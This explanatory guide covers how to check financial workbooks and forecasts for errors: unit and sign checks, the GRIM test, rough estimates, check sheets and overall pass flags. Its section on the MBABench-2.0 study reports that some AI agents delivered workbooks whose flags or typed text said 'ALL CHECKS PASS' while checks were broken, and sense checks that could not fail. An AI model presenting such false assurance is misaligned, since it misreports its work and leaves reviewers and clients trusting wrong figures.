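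The same thing happens in countries' accounts. A country's balance of payments records its transactions with the rest of the world, and the entries should add up to zero. They rarely do, so statisticians publish the remainder as "net errors and omissions". The IMF's *Analysis of Net Errors and Omissions* (2019) reports that the worldwide remainder was relatively low in 2014 because large positive errors in advanced economies offset large negative ones elsewhere, especially in developing Asia. A transaction that statisticians miss entirely leaves no remainder, like the omitted rent payment in the trial balance.

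The IMF also asked members of its statistics committee how large a remainder was acceptable. The 12 replies showed no generally accepted level. Some members recommended tracking the remainder over time, because one that keeps the same sign can point to a weakness in particular accounts. The worldwide remainder was negative every year from 2005 to 2018, which would be very unlikely if the errors were random. An agent that reconciles the same accounts every month can list past remainders next to the current one. A shortfall of 5 in a single month might be a slip, but if about the same shortfall recurs every month for a year, the cause is probably a fee that nobody has booked.

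## Checking units, signs and size

A forecast or next year's budget has no outside record, such as a bank statement, to compare it with. An agent can still check that the units in each formula match, that no figure is impossible and that the result is about the right size. These checks need little outside data, but some miss large errors.

### Carrying units through a formula

When you multiply or divide two quantities, you do the same to their units, and matching units cancel. You can add, subtract or compare two quantities only if they have the same unit. For a company with 120 staff who earn 70,000 dollars a year on average, the payroll is

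$$120\ \text{staff} \times 70{,}000\ \frac{\text{dollars}}{\text{staff} \times \text{year}} = 8{,}400{,}000\ \frac{\text{dollars}}{\text{year}}.$$

The staff units cancel, which leaves dollars per year. If the workbook shows this figure under "monthly cost", the units don't match, and the agent probably forgot to divide by 12 months per year.

Chambers and Erwig (2009), in *Automatic detection of dimension errors in spreadsheets*, use the example of a phone plan with a base fee of 39 dollars and a customer who talks for 25 hours. Suppose the plan includes 1,000 free minutes and charges 0.10 dollars for each further minute. The bill then takes four steps:

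1. 25 hours × 60 minutes per hour = 1,500 minutes
2. 1,500 minutes − 1,000 free minutes = 500 minutes
3. 500 minutes × 0.10 dollars per minute = 50 dollars
4. 50 dollars + 39 dollars = 89 dollars

If the agent leaves out the 60 that converts hours to minutes, the formula subtracts 1,000 minutes from 25 hours. The result is negative, so the spreadsheet treats the extra minutes as zero and gives a believable bill of 39 dollars. A reviewer who checks the units can still catch the error without knowing the right answer, because minutes can't be subtracted from hours without a conversion.

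Excel stores numbers without their units, so the agent has to write the units down. It can put a row of units under the column headings and give each conversion factor its own cell, with a label such as "minutes per hour". Chambers and Erwig describe an older tool, XeLda, that checked units reliably but required the user to label every cell, including the formulas, which they considered a huge amount of extra work. An agent can label the cells in seconds, but it will mislabel any column it has misunderstood.

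### Scale, currency and sign

Labels on financial figures need more than the name of the currency.

| Vague label | Better label | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Revenue (thousand dollars) | Adding it to a column in dollars |
| Exchange rate | Dollars per euro, 30 June | Dividing by the rate instead of multiplying |
| Costs | Costs (dollars, negative) | Subtracting costs that are already negative |
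| Price | Price (dollars per crate, before tax) | Adding it to a price that includes tax |

Treating "thousand dollars" and "dollars" as different units helps catch errors of scale. If one division reports revenue of 2,400 in thousands and another reports 350,000 in dollars, adding the two numbers gives 352,400, but the correct total is 2,750,000 dollars. When the unit includes the scale, the addition fails a unit check until the agent converts one of the figures.

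Misapplied exchange rates cause smaller errors, which are harder to notice. At 1.10 dollars per euro, 500,000 euros are worth 550,000 dollars. An agent that divides instead of multiplying gets 454,545, which is 17% too low but not obviously wrong. The result's unit is wrong, though, because dividing euros by dollars per euro gives euros squared per dollar.

Checking units won't catch a wrong sign, because money paid and money received are both in dollars. If a company has revenue of 900 and the workbook stores its costs as −600, the profit is 900 + (−600) = 300. A formula that subtracts the costs gives 1,500. Profit can't exceed revenue unless the company has other income, so one check is to compare the two. Another is to count and list the positive entries in the cost column, because each should be a refund or something similar.

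### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the weather satellite Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, as it was entering orbit around Mars. The spacecraft cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*.

Mars Climate Orbiter's thrusters fired regularly to remove momentum that had built up in its flywheels. Each firing also changed the spacecraft's course slightly, so the navigators needed to know how strong the push had been. Software on the ground calculated this and wrote it to a file. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the software used pound-seconds, although the specification required newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

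The firings were also 10 to 14 times more frequent than the navigators expected, and the small errors added up over nine months. The navigators planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest point. Later calculations put the true height at about 57 km, and the spacecraft could not survive below 80 km.

Checking only the labels would have found no error, because the specification called for newton-seconds and the navigators' formulas were correct for that unit. A label records what someone intended, so at least one figure in each file is worth testing against a value known from elsewhere.

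The navigators had such a value without knowing it, because the spacecraft made the same calculation on board in the correct units and sent the results to Earth. NASA concluded that comparing these results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error. Dividing the spacecraft's figures by those in the ground file would have been more direct, since the answer would have been about 4.45 every time.

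In April 1999, within a week of starting to use the files, the navigators could also see that something in them was wrong. But they measured the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only movement towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that. They also calculated the flight path in three ways, and the version based only on Doppler data consistently put the spacecraft closer to Mars than the other two did. Nobody resolved the disagreement, and the team discussed it by email instead of filing a formal problem report.

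In the week before arrival, the estimated height fell from 226 km to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. A second estimate can therefore correctly show the direction of an error but still badly understate its size.

When two figures for the same thing disagree, their ratio often identifies the cause.

| Ratio | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | One figure is in thousands |
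| 100 | Cents and dollars, or percentages and fractions |
| 12 | Monthly and annual figures |
| 4.45 | Pounds of force and newtons |
| 1.21, with an exchange rate of 1.10 | Dividing by the rate instead of multiplying |
| −1 | Opposite sign conventions |

### Unit errors in spreadsheets and robot software

Chambers and Erwig built an Excel add-in that infers units from column headings and follows them through the formulas. In a collection of 4,498 spreadsheets, 1,977 contained formulas and 487 had recognisable units. They tested the add-in on 40 of the 487, and it reported 21 errors in 17 spreadsheets. Three were false alarms, and the other 18 were real mismatches that people had copied into 105 cells.

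Fifteen of the 18 involved adding different units, such as dollars and hours, or a result that didn't match its heading. Two formulas multiplied dollars by dollars. Some of these may have been harmless, because the number could be right and only the heading wrong. In 10 of the 40 spreadsheets, Chambers and Erwig corrected headings by hand because the add-in couldn't work them out.

The false alarms came from headings that looked like units but weren't. For example, a spreadsheet can correctly add hourly passes to day passes, because both are counts of passes rather than amounts of time.

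Robot software handles many physical quantities, so researchers have also searched it for unit errors. In *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017) examined 213 open-source systems and found inconsistencies in 11% of them. Their tool's highest-confidence reports were correct 87% of the time. The same researchers later searched 3,484 collections of robot code and found inconsistencies in 6%.

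One program in the larger search calculated a distance by adding a squared length to a length that the programmer had forgotten to square. With lengths of 3 and 1, this gives 9 + 1 = 10, which is right only because 1 squared is 1, so a test with those numbers would pass. The unit check reveals the error whatever the numbers are, since square metres can't be added to metres.

A unit mismatch in code can be deliberate. In *Is it a Bug?*, Canelas, Tabor and colleagues read the code behind 180 mismatches that an analysis program had reported. Only a minority were ordinary programming errors such as typos, and many were intentional. For example, robots with two driven wheels often steer by combining forward speed and turning speed, which is standard practice even though their units differ. Canelas and colleagues warn that reporting such cases as bugs makes programmers trust the tool less.

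Workbooks have similar cases. A supplier score might add points for price to points for delivery time, and an agent that labels the columns "dollars" and "days" will get a false alarm from the unit check. The better fix here is to label the weights, for instance as "points per day", so that both terms are in points.

### What matching units can't show

A unit check misses errors that leave the units unchanged. One of Chambers and Erwig's examples calculates each car's range by multiplying the fuel in its tank by its miles per gallon. If the formula for a VW Bug uses the fuel from the row below, which belongs to a Camry, the result is still in miles. To catch the mismatch between cars, the check also has to track the row labels. In a second paper, *Combining Spatial and Semantic Label Analysis* (2009), Chambers and Erwig report that adding such labels can significantly raise the share of errors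 detected.

A wrong rate can also have the right units. Last year's average salary is in dollars per person per year, and so is a salary with two digits swapped. If the agent types 600 into the cell for minutes per hour, a units check will miss the error unless the software has the correct value, 60, built in.

Two figures can also have the same unit but different starting points. A robot may measure one position from its own body and another from the corner of the room, both in metres, so adding or comparing them directly makes no sense. *PHYSFRAME* (2021) is a tool that looks for such errors. In 180 robot projects, it reported 190 inconsistencies, of which 154 were real.

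An agent building a workbook can confuse prices before tax with prices after tax, London times with New York times, or 2020 dollars with 2026 dollars. Writing the difference into the unit, as in "dollars before tax", lets a unit check catch the mistake.

### Values that cannot occur

Some results are wrong whatever the inputs were. An agent needs only a lower or upper limit to check for them, but most limits have exceptions that the agent should know about.

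| Value | Why it looks impossible | When it can be right |
|---|---|---|
| A division earns 120% of the company's profit | A part can't exceed the whole | Other divisions made losses |
| Stock of −15 boxes | A warehouse can't hold fewer than none | Someone recorded a delivery late |
| A delivery dated before its order | Orders come first | Someone entered a phone order afterwards |
| Average pay of 130,000 when no group averages more than 120,000 | An average can't exceed its largest part | Never |

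If the agent applies the limit only to the closing balance, it can miss errors that a check on every row of the running balance would catch. Suppose a warehouse starts the day with 40 boxes, ships 55 and then receives 30. The closing balance of 15 passes, but the balance after the shipment was −15, so either the delivery came first or one of the numbers is wrong.

A limit check also passes any wrong value that falls within the limits. Suppose the 120 staff consist of 100 employees who earn 60,000 on average and 20 managers who earn 120,000 on average. The overall average is 70,000. An agent that ignores the group sizes and averages the two averages gets 90,000, which passes the check because it lies between 60,000 and 120,000.

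### Impossible averages and the GRIM test

Twenty people rate a service with a whole number from 1 to 5, and the agent reports a mean of 3.48. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 20 × 3.48 is 69.6. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings has a mean of 3.48.

Nick Brown and James Heathers call this check GRIM, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". In *The GRIM Test*, they applied it to 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Only 71 had means that the test could check. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible mean and 16 had more than one. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received it for nine. The data confirmed at least one reporting error in each of the nine.

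The Excel formula `=ROUND(ROUND(3.48*20,0)/20,2)=3.48` runs the test. It finds the nearest possible total, calculates the mean from it and compares that mean with the reported one. Here it returns FALSE.

The test is strongest for small groups. With $n$ answers, where $n$ is below 100, only $n$ of every 100 two-decimal values are possible. A wrong mean that is otherwise random therefore fails with probability

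$$1 - \frac{n}{100},$$

which is 80% for 20 answers and 10% for 90. From 100 answers on, every two-decimal mean is possible and the test is useless. If each person answers five questions and the agent averages them all, 20 people already give 100 answers.

A failed check can provide a clue to what went wrong, though it doesn't identify the error. The smallest number of answers that can produce a mean of 3.48 is 21, with a total of 73. The agent may have counted one person twice, or 21 people may have answered and the 20 in the report is wrong.

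The same reasoning works for percentages, which agents often include in summaries. If an agent reports that 37% of 12 suppliers raised their prices, something is wrong, because 4 of 12 is 33% and 5 of 12 is 42%. Perhaps some suppliers didn't reply, so the percentage covers fewer than 12.

Rounding can cause false alarms. Eight answers that add up to 25 have a mean of exactly 3.125. Excel rounds this to 3.13, but Python's standard rounding function gives 3.12. A correct mean that an agent calculated in Python could therefore fail the Excel formula.

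### Estimating the result another way

The staff payroll estimate of 8.4 million came from two numbers that a manager might know from memory, so it is useful for checking a detailed payroll model with a line for every employee and payday.

Suppose the company pays its staff twice a month, and the agent enters the full monthly salary on both paydays. The model has the right number of payments (120 × 24 = 2,880), so a row count passes, and every salary matches the personnel file. But the total is 16.8 million, twice the estimate, and a reviewer who knows the headcount and the average salary can see this at once.

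Another agent lists the 46 monthly payments of 2,500 left on a loan but omits one, so its total is 112,500 instead of 115,000, or 2.2% too low. A reviewer who thinks of the loan as having "about four more years" would estimate 48 × 2,500 = 120,000. The agent's total is about 6% below that estimate, well within a 20% tolerance, so the check passes. Counting the payments would have revealed the missing one.

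The average salary has to come from an independent source, such as last year's accounts, and not from the agent's own model.

### How large an error an estimate can catch

Let $T$ be the correct result and $e$ the error in the deliverable, so that the deliverable shows $T+e$. The estimate has an error of its own, $u$, so it equals $T+u$. With a tolerance of $t$, the check passes when

$$|(T+e)-(T+u)| = |e-u| \le t.$$

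Suppose the estimate can be off by at most $U$ in either direction. If the deliverable is correct, $e$ is zero and the difference is $|u|$, which can be as large as $U$. The tolerance must therefore be at least $U$ to avoid false alarms.

With $t = U$, an error larger than $2U$ always fails the check, because the estimate is off by at most $U$. If the estimate is exactly right, errors up to $U$ pass and larger ones fail. An error smaller than $U$ can fail only if the estimate is wrong in the opposite direction. An estimate can therefore be expected to catch only errors larger than its own uncertainty.

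If every value of $u$ between $-U$ and $U$ is equally likely, the chance of catching an error up to $2U$ is simply

$$\frac{|e|}{2U}.$$

If the estimate can be off by 20%, the check has about a 5% chance of catching the missing loan payment and a 50% chance of catching an error of 20%. It is certain to catch the doubled payroll, which is off by 100%.

An agent should work out the uncertainty from the inputs rather than pick 20% out of habit. If the headcount could be 5% off and the average salary 10% off, the payroll could be anywhere from 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 to 1.05 × 1.10 = 1.155 times the estimate, or about 7.2 to 9.7 million.

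A more detailed check usually catches more errors. If the model leaves out one month of payroll, the annual total is 700,000 too low, which is an 8% difference and passes a 20% tolerance. If the agent instead compares each month with an estimate of 700,000, the missing month is off by 100%. In computer simulations of auditors' estimates, Law and Willett's *The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors* found that noisier data made the estimates worse at detecting errors, and that modelling the underlying transactions in more detail appeared to make up for this.

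Checking in more detail also helps catch errors that cancel out. *DREAMS* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that simulates materials. In one comparison, an agent without the system's safeguards got nearly the right final value even though only 81% of the essential steps had succeeded. The value was the difference between two energies, and the errors in them partly cancelled. Comparing only the final value with an estimate would have missed those errors. In a workbook, the growth in costs from one year to the next can look right when the same supplier is missing from both years, so each year's total needs its own estimate.

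People also tend to trust a rough estimate too much once it agrees with the figure being checked. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* tested a remedy in an experiment on auditors. Those who had to assess the weaknesses of a rough procedure before calculating its result gave it less weight than those who didn't. The same step made no difference to graduate auditing students, who may have known too little about what makes an estimate precise. An agent can apply the remedy by writing down the estimate, its inputs and the tolerance before it builds the model. This also prevents it from widening the tolerance to fit the result.

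### How many errors auditors find this way

Auditors call such comparisons analytical procedures and have studied them for decades. In 1982 Hylas and Ashton examined 281 errors that had led to corrections on 152 audits. Auditors had first found a large proportion of these errors through analytical procedures or conversations with the client. Ashton later took part in a study of 368 proposed corrections from 186 audits. Auditors had identified the need for about half of those through questions to the client, expectations based on the previous year's errors, or analytical procedures.

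According to a thesis by Swan, auditors have claimed a higher share for analytical procedures alone since 1982, saying that these procedures first identify more than 40% of all errors. The later study's results are consistent with that figure only if the other two methods found very few errors.

These are shares of the errors that auditors found. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, by Caster, Massey and Wright, points out that most studies rely on detected errors and assume that they are representative of the rest. Suppose a set of accounts has 100 errors, auditors find 40, and analytical procedures signal 20 of those 40. The procedures have signalled half of the errors found but only a fifth of all errors.

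The errors that auditors miss are also likely to differ from the ones they find. An error that lies within the uncertainty of every estimate is less likely to be found and counted, so the figures probably overstate how well the method works. Simulations like Law and Willett's avoid this problem because the researchers know about every error they put in, although simulated accounts are simpler than real ones.

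Auditors can also ask the client about anything odd, which is how they found many of the errors in these studies. An agent working overnight has nobody to ask, but it can list questions in the deliverable, such as why travel costs doubled in March.

### Planted faults in a search for new materials

*An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an agent that searches for porous crystals that could capture carbon dioxide. Before each step, the agent writes down the range in which it expects key figures to fall, such as the share of files that fail a test. Afterwards, it compares its results with that range.

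Three programs check in turn whether each crystal structure is usable. Chen and colleagues took batches of 200 files and, in some, planted faults in the programs' results that caused no error message. In three batches, they gave 20 rejected files the scores of accepted ones, so bad structures passed. In six others, they marked 6 or 12 good files as faulty. Another 15 batches had no planted fault, but some looked unusual for genuine reasons.

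Chen and colleagues drew 500 random batches and set the normal range for each count to cover 98% of them. They then compared four methods, giving these ranges to each.

| Method | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Reran a program whenever a count fell outside a range tuned beforehand | Reran programs on many sound batches |
| Language model without tools | Judged from the figures alone | Missed almost all the faults |
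| Agent with tools | Decided for itself what to check | Balanced accuracy of 0.82 |
| Full system | Checked unusual counts after every step by rerunning a sample of the files, then reviewed all the steps | Balanced accuracy of 0.92 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faulty and on sound batches, so a method that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. The agent with tools did worse than the full system mainly because it missed faulty files that had been accepted. People who investigate problems tend to make the same mistake, because they are more likely to recheck rejected files than accepted ones.

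False alarms are hard to avoid with ranges like these. A sound batch has a 2% chance of falling outside the range for any one count. If a workbook checks ten unrelated counts, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. For the test, Chen and colleagues also deliberately chose sound batches that resembled faulty ones, so the rule would probably do better on ordinary data.

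The full system did better because it investigated unusual counts. It reran a program on a few files, which could show whether the result was wrong or the batch was just unusual. The language model without tools had the same ranges but could not run this check.

The test had only nine faulty batches, although Chen and colleagues ran each method that used a language model five times per batch. It also favoured range checks, because every faulty batch had at least one count outside its normal range. A fault that affected only one or two files in 200 could easily leave every count within its range, so nothing would have prompted the agent to look.

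## Showing the checks so that a reviewer can confirm them at a glance

A reviewer needs to be able to find each check and see what it compares. In a workbook, the simplest way to do this is to list all the checks on one sheet and put an overall flag on the first page. ICAEW's *Financial Modelling Code* (2024), guidance from a British accountants' institute, recommends this kind of summary and calls the overall flag a master check. It also suggests repeating the flag at the top of every sheet, in the rows that stay visible as the reader scrolls.

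### A check block, column by column

The sheet below checks the workbook of six invoices, from which the agent has left out invoice 1044. The letters and numbers label the spreadsheet's columns and rows.

| | A: Check | B: Workbook | C: Expected | D: Source of expected figure | E: Difference | F: Tolerance | G: Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Row count | 5 | 6 | Supplier's statement, 30 June, number of lines | −1 | 0 | FAIL |
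| 6 | Control total | 9,525 | 10,000 | Supplier's statement, 30 June, total | −475 | 0 | FAIL |
| 7 | Hash total | 5,217 | 6,261 | Supplier's statement, 30 June, sum of invoice numbers | −1,044 | 0 | FAIL |
| 8 | Department split | 9,525 | 9,525 | Total of the workbook's amount column | 0 | 0 | OK |

Column B uses formulas to count or add up the current rows. The first three expected figures were typed in from the supplier's statement, so they stay the same when the workbook changes. Column D describes the source precisely enough for the reviewer to open it and find the figure, which a vague entry such as "Source data" would not allow.

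Column E subtracts one figure from the other, with `=B5-C5` in row 5. Column G compares the difference with the tolerance:

`=IF(ABS(E5)<=F5,"OK","FAIL")`

The tolerance has its own column because few readers would notice it inside a formula. FM magazine's *Excel modelling*, a guide to building such checks, also recommends making it a separate, named input.

The reviewer can identify the missing invoice by its number and amount from the differences, whereas the three FAILs show only that something is wrong.

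Showing both figures also helps when a check passes. If the formulas in columns B and C point to empty cells by mistake, Excel treats both as zero, so the difference is zero and the check shows OK. A reviewer who sees only the OK has no reason to doubt it, but a control total of 0 for six invoices is obviously wrong.

Excel itself can cause tiny differences because it stores most decimal fractions as approximations. Yeldham (2021), in *Intro to Financial Modelling part 12*, gives the example `=(0.5-0.4-0.1)`, which doesn't come to exactly zero. The six invoices are whole amounts, so a tolerance of zero works. For amounts with cents, a tolerance of half a cent ignores these errors and still catches a difference of one cent. The difference column should also display enough decimals, because a column of whole numbers would show a difference of 0.40 as 0 next to the word FAIL.

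A workbook can be correct and still show something that deserves attention, such as a forecast that a company will run out of cash in May. FM magazine and Yeldham both call such warnings alerts and distinguish them from errors in the workbook. Giving alerts their own flag is sensible, because a reviewer who gets used to seeing a red flag for the cash shortfall may miss one for a balance sheet that doesn't balance.

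A PDF report or CSV file can't contain live formulas, but the agent can still give the same columns in an appendix or a separate file, with instructions for recomputing each figure, such as the command that counts the lines in the file. The reviewer has to run the command to confirm the figure, because the printed figures show only what the agent wrote down at the time.

### An overall flag that ignores broken checks

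Some reviewers will look at nothing but the overall flag. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, found this flag in a workbook built by the model Grok 4.6:

`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")`

The formula counts the cells from D7 to D30 that contain the word FAIL, and shows OK if there are none. But a broken check contains an error value such as #VALUE! instead of FAIL, so the formula doesn't count it. Microsoft's *How to correct a #VALUE! error* describes #VALUE! as a very general error, meaning that something is wrong with a formula or the cells it refers to.

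Suppose the agent enters invoice 1045 as 1,290 instead of 1,920. Only the control total can catch this error. But the agent has also typed the expected total as "10,000 dollars", which Excel treats as text. Excel can't subtract text from a number, so the control total's difference and result both show #VALUE!. The other three checks pass, so the flag finds no FAIL and the first page shows OK, even though the total is 630 too low.

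A check that uses COUNTIF to count rows in another workbook may work while the agent has both files open but fail when the reviewer opens only one. According to Microsoft's *How to correct a #VALUE! error in the COUNTIF/COUNTIFS function*, these functions return #VALUE! when they refer to a closed workbook. Copying the source rows into a sheet of the delivered workbook avoids this, provided that the agent also compares the copy with the original.

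The repair is to count the passes and require them to equal the number of checks:

`=IF(COUNTIF(G5:G8,"OK")=COUNTA(A5:A8),"OK","FAIL")`

COUNTA counts non-empty cells, which here are the names of the checks. The next table compares the two kinds of flag when the other three checks pass.

| Result cell of the control total | Flag that counts FAIL | Flag that counts OK |
|---|---|---|
| OK | OK | OK |
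| FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |
| #VALUE! | OK | FAIL |
| Empty | OK | FAIL |
| "Failed" instead of "FAIL" | OK | FAIL |

Counting the names in column A is safer than counting the results in column G. If someone deletes a result, COUNTA no longer counts that cell, so three passes out of three remaining results would look complete.

If someone deletes the whole row, however, the name disappears too, and the flag shows OK with three checks instead of four. Typing the number 4 into the formula would catch this, but would cause a false alarm whenever someone adds a check. Another option is to show the count beside the flag, as in "4 of 4 checks pass", and state the intended number of checks in the message sent with the workbook.

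FM magazine uses numbers instead of words. Each check returns 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes, so that adding them up gives the number of problems. Before testing whether a balance sheet balances, the magazine's formulas test whether Excel can calculate the difference at all:

`=IF(ISERROR(C6-C10),1,0)`

If this check returns 1, the balance check below it returns 0, so the summary counts the problem only once. The overall check uses the MAX function to return the largest value in the list. MAX has an advantage over counting FAILs because it returns an error if any value in the list is an error. But it ignores empty cells, so it can still miss a deleted check.

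Flags that count failed checks are older than AI agents. In ICAEW's *Excel hell* (2010), a newsletter for interim managers, the overall flag counts how many checks are FALSE. It catches error values too, because each sheet has a check that turns any error value into FALSE. If someone copies the flag without those checks, it will no longer catch error values.

### Results that cannot change

The repaired flag still relies on the word OK in each row, and a row can contain that word for the wrong reason, such as error suppression. Excel's IFERROR function replaces an error with a value the author chooses, so if the difference column contains `=IFERROR(B6-C6,0)`, a subtraction that fails shows a difference of zero and the row passes.

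IFERROR is useful in the result column if it turns errors into failures:

`=IFERROR(IF(ABS(E6)<=F6,"OK","FAIL"),"FAIL")`

Column E should still show the error itself, so that the reviewer can tell a check that broke from one that found a difference.

Suppressed errors in the work itself are easier to catch. If the agent looks up each invoice's amount and enters zero when a lookup fails, the control total will be too low by the actual amount of the missing invoice, and the check will fail.

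The result may also be plain text that an agent typed into a cell, such as "OK" or "ALL CHECKS PASS", after checking the figures some other way. This text won't change if the figures do. The reviewer can click on the cell to see whether it contains a formula, or use Excel's "Show Formulas" command to inspect the whole sheet at once.

A check cell's colour can also be fixed when it should depend on the result. Poeltl and colleagues found overall flags with a fixed green or blue fill, which would stay that colour even if the text changed to FAIL. Excel's conditional formatting changes a cell's colour according to a rule, and Yeldham advises reserving one strong colour, such as red, for errors. It is safer to give the cell a red fill and add a rule that turns it green only when it contains OK, because the cell then stays red if the rule disappears or the formula returns an error.

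FM magazine's template has a Yes/No switch for each check, and setting it to "No" makes the check pass whatever the figures are. This is useful while the workbook is being built, because a half-finished balance sheet can't balance, but the magazine says every check should be on before anyone uses the workbook. A switched-off check could show "OFF" instead of passing, so that the repaired flag fails until someone turns the check back on.

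Finally, Excel can be set to recalculate formulas only on request, and even a well-built flag may then show an old result. ICAEW advises against leaving a workbook in this manual mode, since users may not realise that its results are out of date.

### Breaking an input on purpose

Changing an input and watching the flag reveals most of these faults without reading formulas. The agent can do this on a copy before handing over the work and should try at least one change for each check.

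| Change to the correct workbook | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Raise invoice 1041 from 1,200 to 1,300 | The control total fails by 100 |
| Delete the row for invoice 1044 | The row count, control total and hash total fail by −1, −475 and −1,044 |
| Misspell the department of invoice 1041 as "Slaes" | The department split fails by −1,200 |
| Replace the amount of invoice 1041 with `=NA()`, which produces an error value | The control total and department split show an error in column E and FAIL in column G |

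The overall flag should show FAIL and turn red after each change, then show OK and turn green again once the agent restores the input. The last change in the table is easy to forget, but it is the only one that exposes a flag that counts only FAILs.

The change has to be made in the data, because typing FAIL into a result cell would test only the flag. The reviewer should also check that the expected figures don't change. If invoice 1041 goes up by 100 and the expected control total also rises from 10,000 to 10,100, the expected figure isn't independent of the workbook.

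ICAEW recommends a similar test for whole financial models. The builder predicts how the results should respond to certain changes, then makes the changes and compares the actual results with the prediction.

An agent that writes a workbook with a program may never have seen the results of its formulas. Poeltl and colleagues found generated files whose formulas turned into #NAME? errors when a program recalculated them. This error usually means that Excel doesn't recognise a name in the formula. So the agent should first recalculate the finished file in a spreadsheet program and read the results back.

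The agent can list its test changes and their effects under the check block, but that list is only the agent's own report. A reviewer can test the check directly in about ten seconds by changing one amount, seeing whether the flag changes, and undoing the edit.

### Check sheets in MBABench-2.0

Poeltl and colleagues examined agents' checks as part of MBABench-2.0, a test of whether agents can build a financial workbook from only the inputs and instructions. Finance experts wrote its 101 tasks, the longest of which would take a modeller with a few years' experience an estimated 33 hours. The study tested more than 20 agents, each combining one of eight models with a product such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or an Excel add-in.

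The test has 129 criteria, of which 14 concern errors and checks. Those 14 include a separate check sheet, an overall flag and the absence of visible error values. A workbook passes if all its final answers are right and it violates at most eight other criteria, with stricter limits for the most important ones. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed 16% of the tasks.

Fixed rules graded 20 of the criteria, and the model GPT-5.6 Sol graded the other 109. Experts also graded 12 of the workbooks. The model's verdicts matched 96.4% of theirs, but it missed 11.1% of the violations they found. Because the model misses violations more often than it reports false ones, Poeltl and colleagues treat the pass rates as upper limits.

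Every agent received a page or two of house standards, like those a firm might give its staff. The standards called for a check sheet, a single flag on the cover that turns red if any check fails, and a comparison of the main results with benchmarks or similar companies. Nearly every agent delivered a check sheet, usually with an overall flag. In both Codex and ChatGPT, GPT-6 Astra linked its flag to the checks, and the flag turned red when one failed.

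In dozens of workbooks from several agents, however, the flag could show OK while some of the checks were broken. This probably affected a few percent of the 1,414 workbooks in a closer analysis of 14 agents on all 101 tasks. Poeltl and colleagues consider a false OK worse for a client than no feedback at all.

In one workbook Claude Opus 5 produced, 18 of the check formulas returned #VALUE!. The model often wrote checks that did arithmetic on whole columns at once, which can fail unless the author enters them as array formulas. Calculating the difference in each row and then taking the largest would have avoided the problem. In another of its workbooks, the summary showed "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt calculation contained #NAME? errors.

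The model that graded the workbooks read their formulas and settings but didn't change any inputs. It had to infer from the formulas how a workbook would respond to different inputs, so it may have missed some flags that would fail in use.

### Sense checks that look only inward

The agents' sense checks were also weak because almost all of them compared the workbook with itself. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. An average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs, so this check can't fail.

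Suppose sales in the past five years were 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and the forecast is their average, 100. The workbook checks that the forecast lies between the lowest and highest past sales, and it does. If the agent enters the last figure as 1,200 by mistake, the forecast becomes 316, which lies between 80 and 1,200, so the check still passes. Comparing the forecast with something outside the workbook, such as the company's production capacity, could reveal the mistake.

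Claude Fable 5.1 did better than most in Claude Code and Claude Cowork. It often compared results such as profit margins, debt coverage and bond prices with an outside range or a stated judgment, and often recorded who made the judgment and when. Opus 5 did something similar in Claude Cowork. On a loan task, for example, it compared the instalment, interest burden and yield with outside ranges.

Fable sometimes took its ranges from the workbook's own inputs, so the reviewer still needs to see the source of each range. Comparisons with a range were also rare when agents worked through an Excel add-in, even with Opus 5 as the model. The software around a model can therefore affect which checks a reviewer receives.

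GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate, although its sense checks used no data from outside the workbook. In one case, it put a note beside them saying it had no external benchmarks. This is more useful than an invented range because the reviewer can see what to look up. Better sense checks probably wouldn't have raised the pass rates much, since Poeltl and colleagues attributed only 2% of the wrong workbooks to missing sense checks.

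### Whether a pass mark makes reviewers less careful

A green flag could do harm if it makes reviewers stop looking for errors that the checks don't cover. Direct evidence on this is scarce. None of the studies below gave reviewers the same faulty workbook with and without a green flag and compared how many errors they missed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on people who use companies' AI advisers, also found few direct studies of how people verify wrong answers in real settings. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that an interface may create false reassurance if it only signals that an answer has support, but says this still needs testing with users.

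The closest parallel is a university course that labelled AI-generated study materials as verified by an expert. According to *Verified, not generated* (2026), students' accounts suggest that they relied on the label to save themselves the effort of checking. This was reasonable, because a tutor they knew had checked the materials. The paper warns that the label could remain after the checking became careless, and recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when. It didn't measure whether the label caused students to miss more errors.

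Some people are willing to skip checking even without a mark showing that a check passed. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 participants rated their trust in unchecked AI summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5 after a short session with a system for reviewing research literature. These ratings are self-reported, and participants might check more carefully when their own work depends on the summaries.

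Supporting information can change how readily people accept an answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to judge AI answers, 70% of which were correct. People with a tool that supplied supporting information worked faster than those with only the PDF. The group whose supporting information came from a language model also accepted and trusted the answers more. Check blocks are also meant to shorten reviews, so a study of them would have to measure missed errors as well as time.

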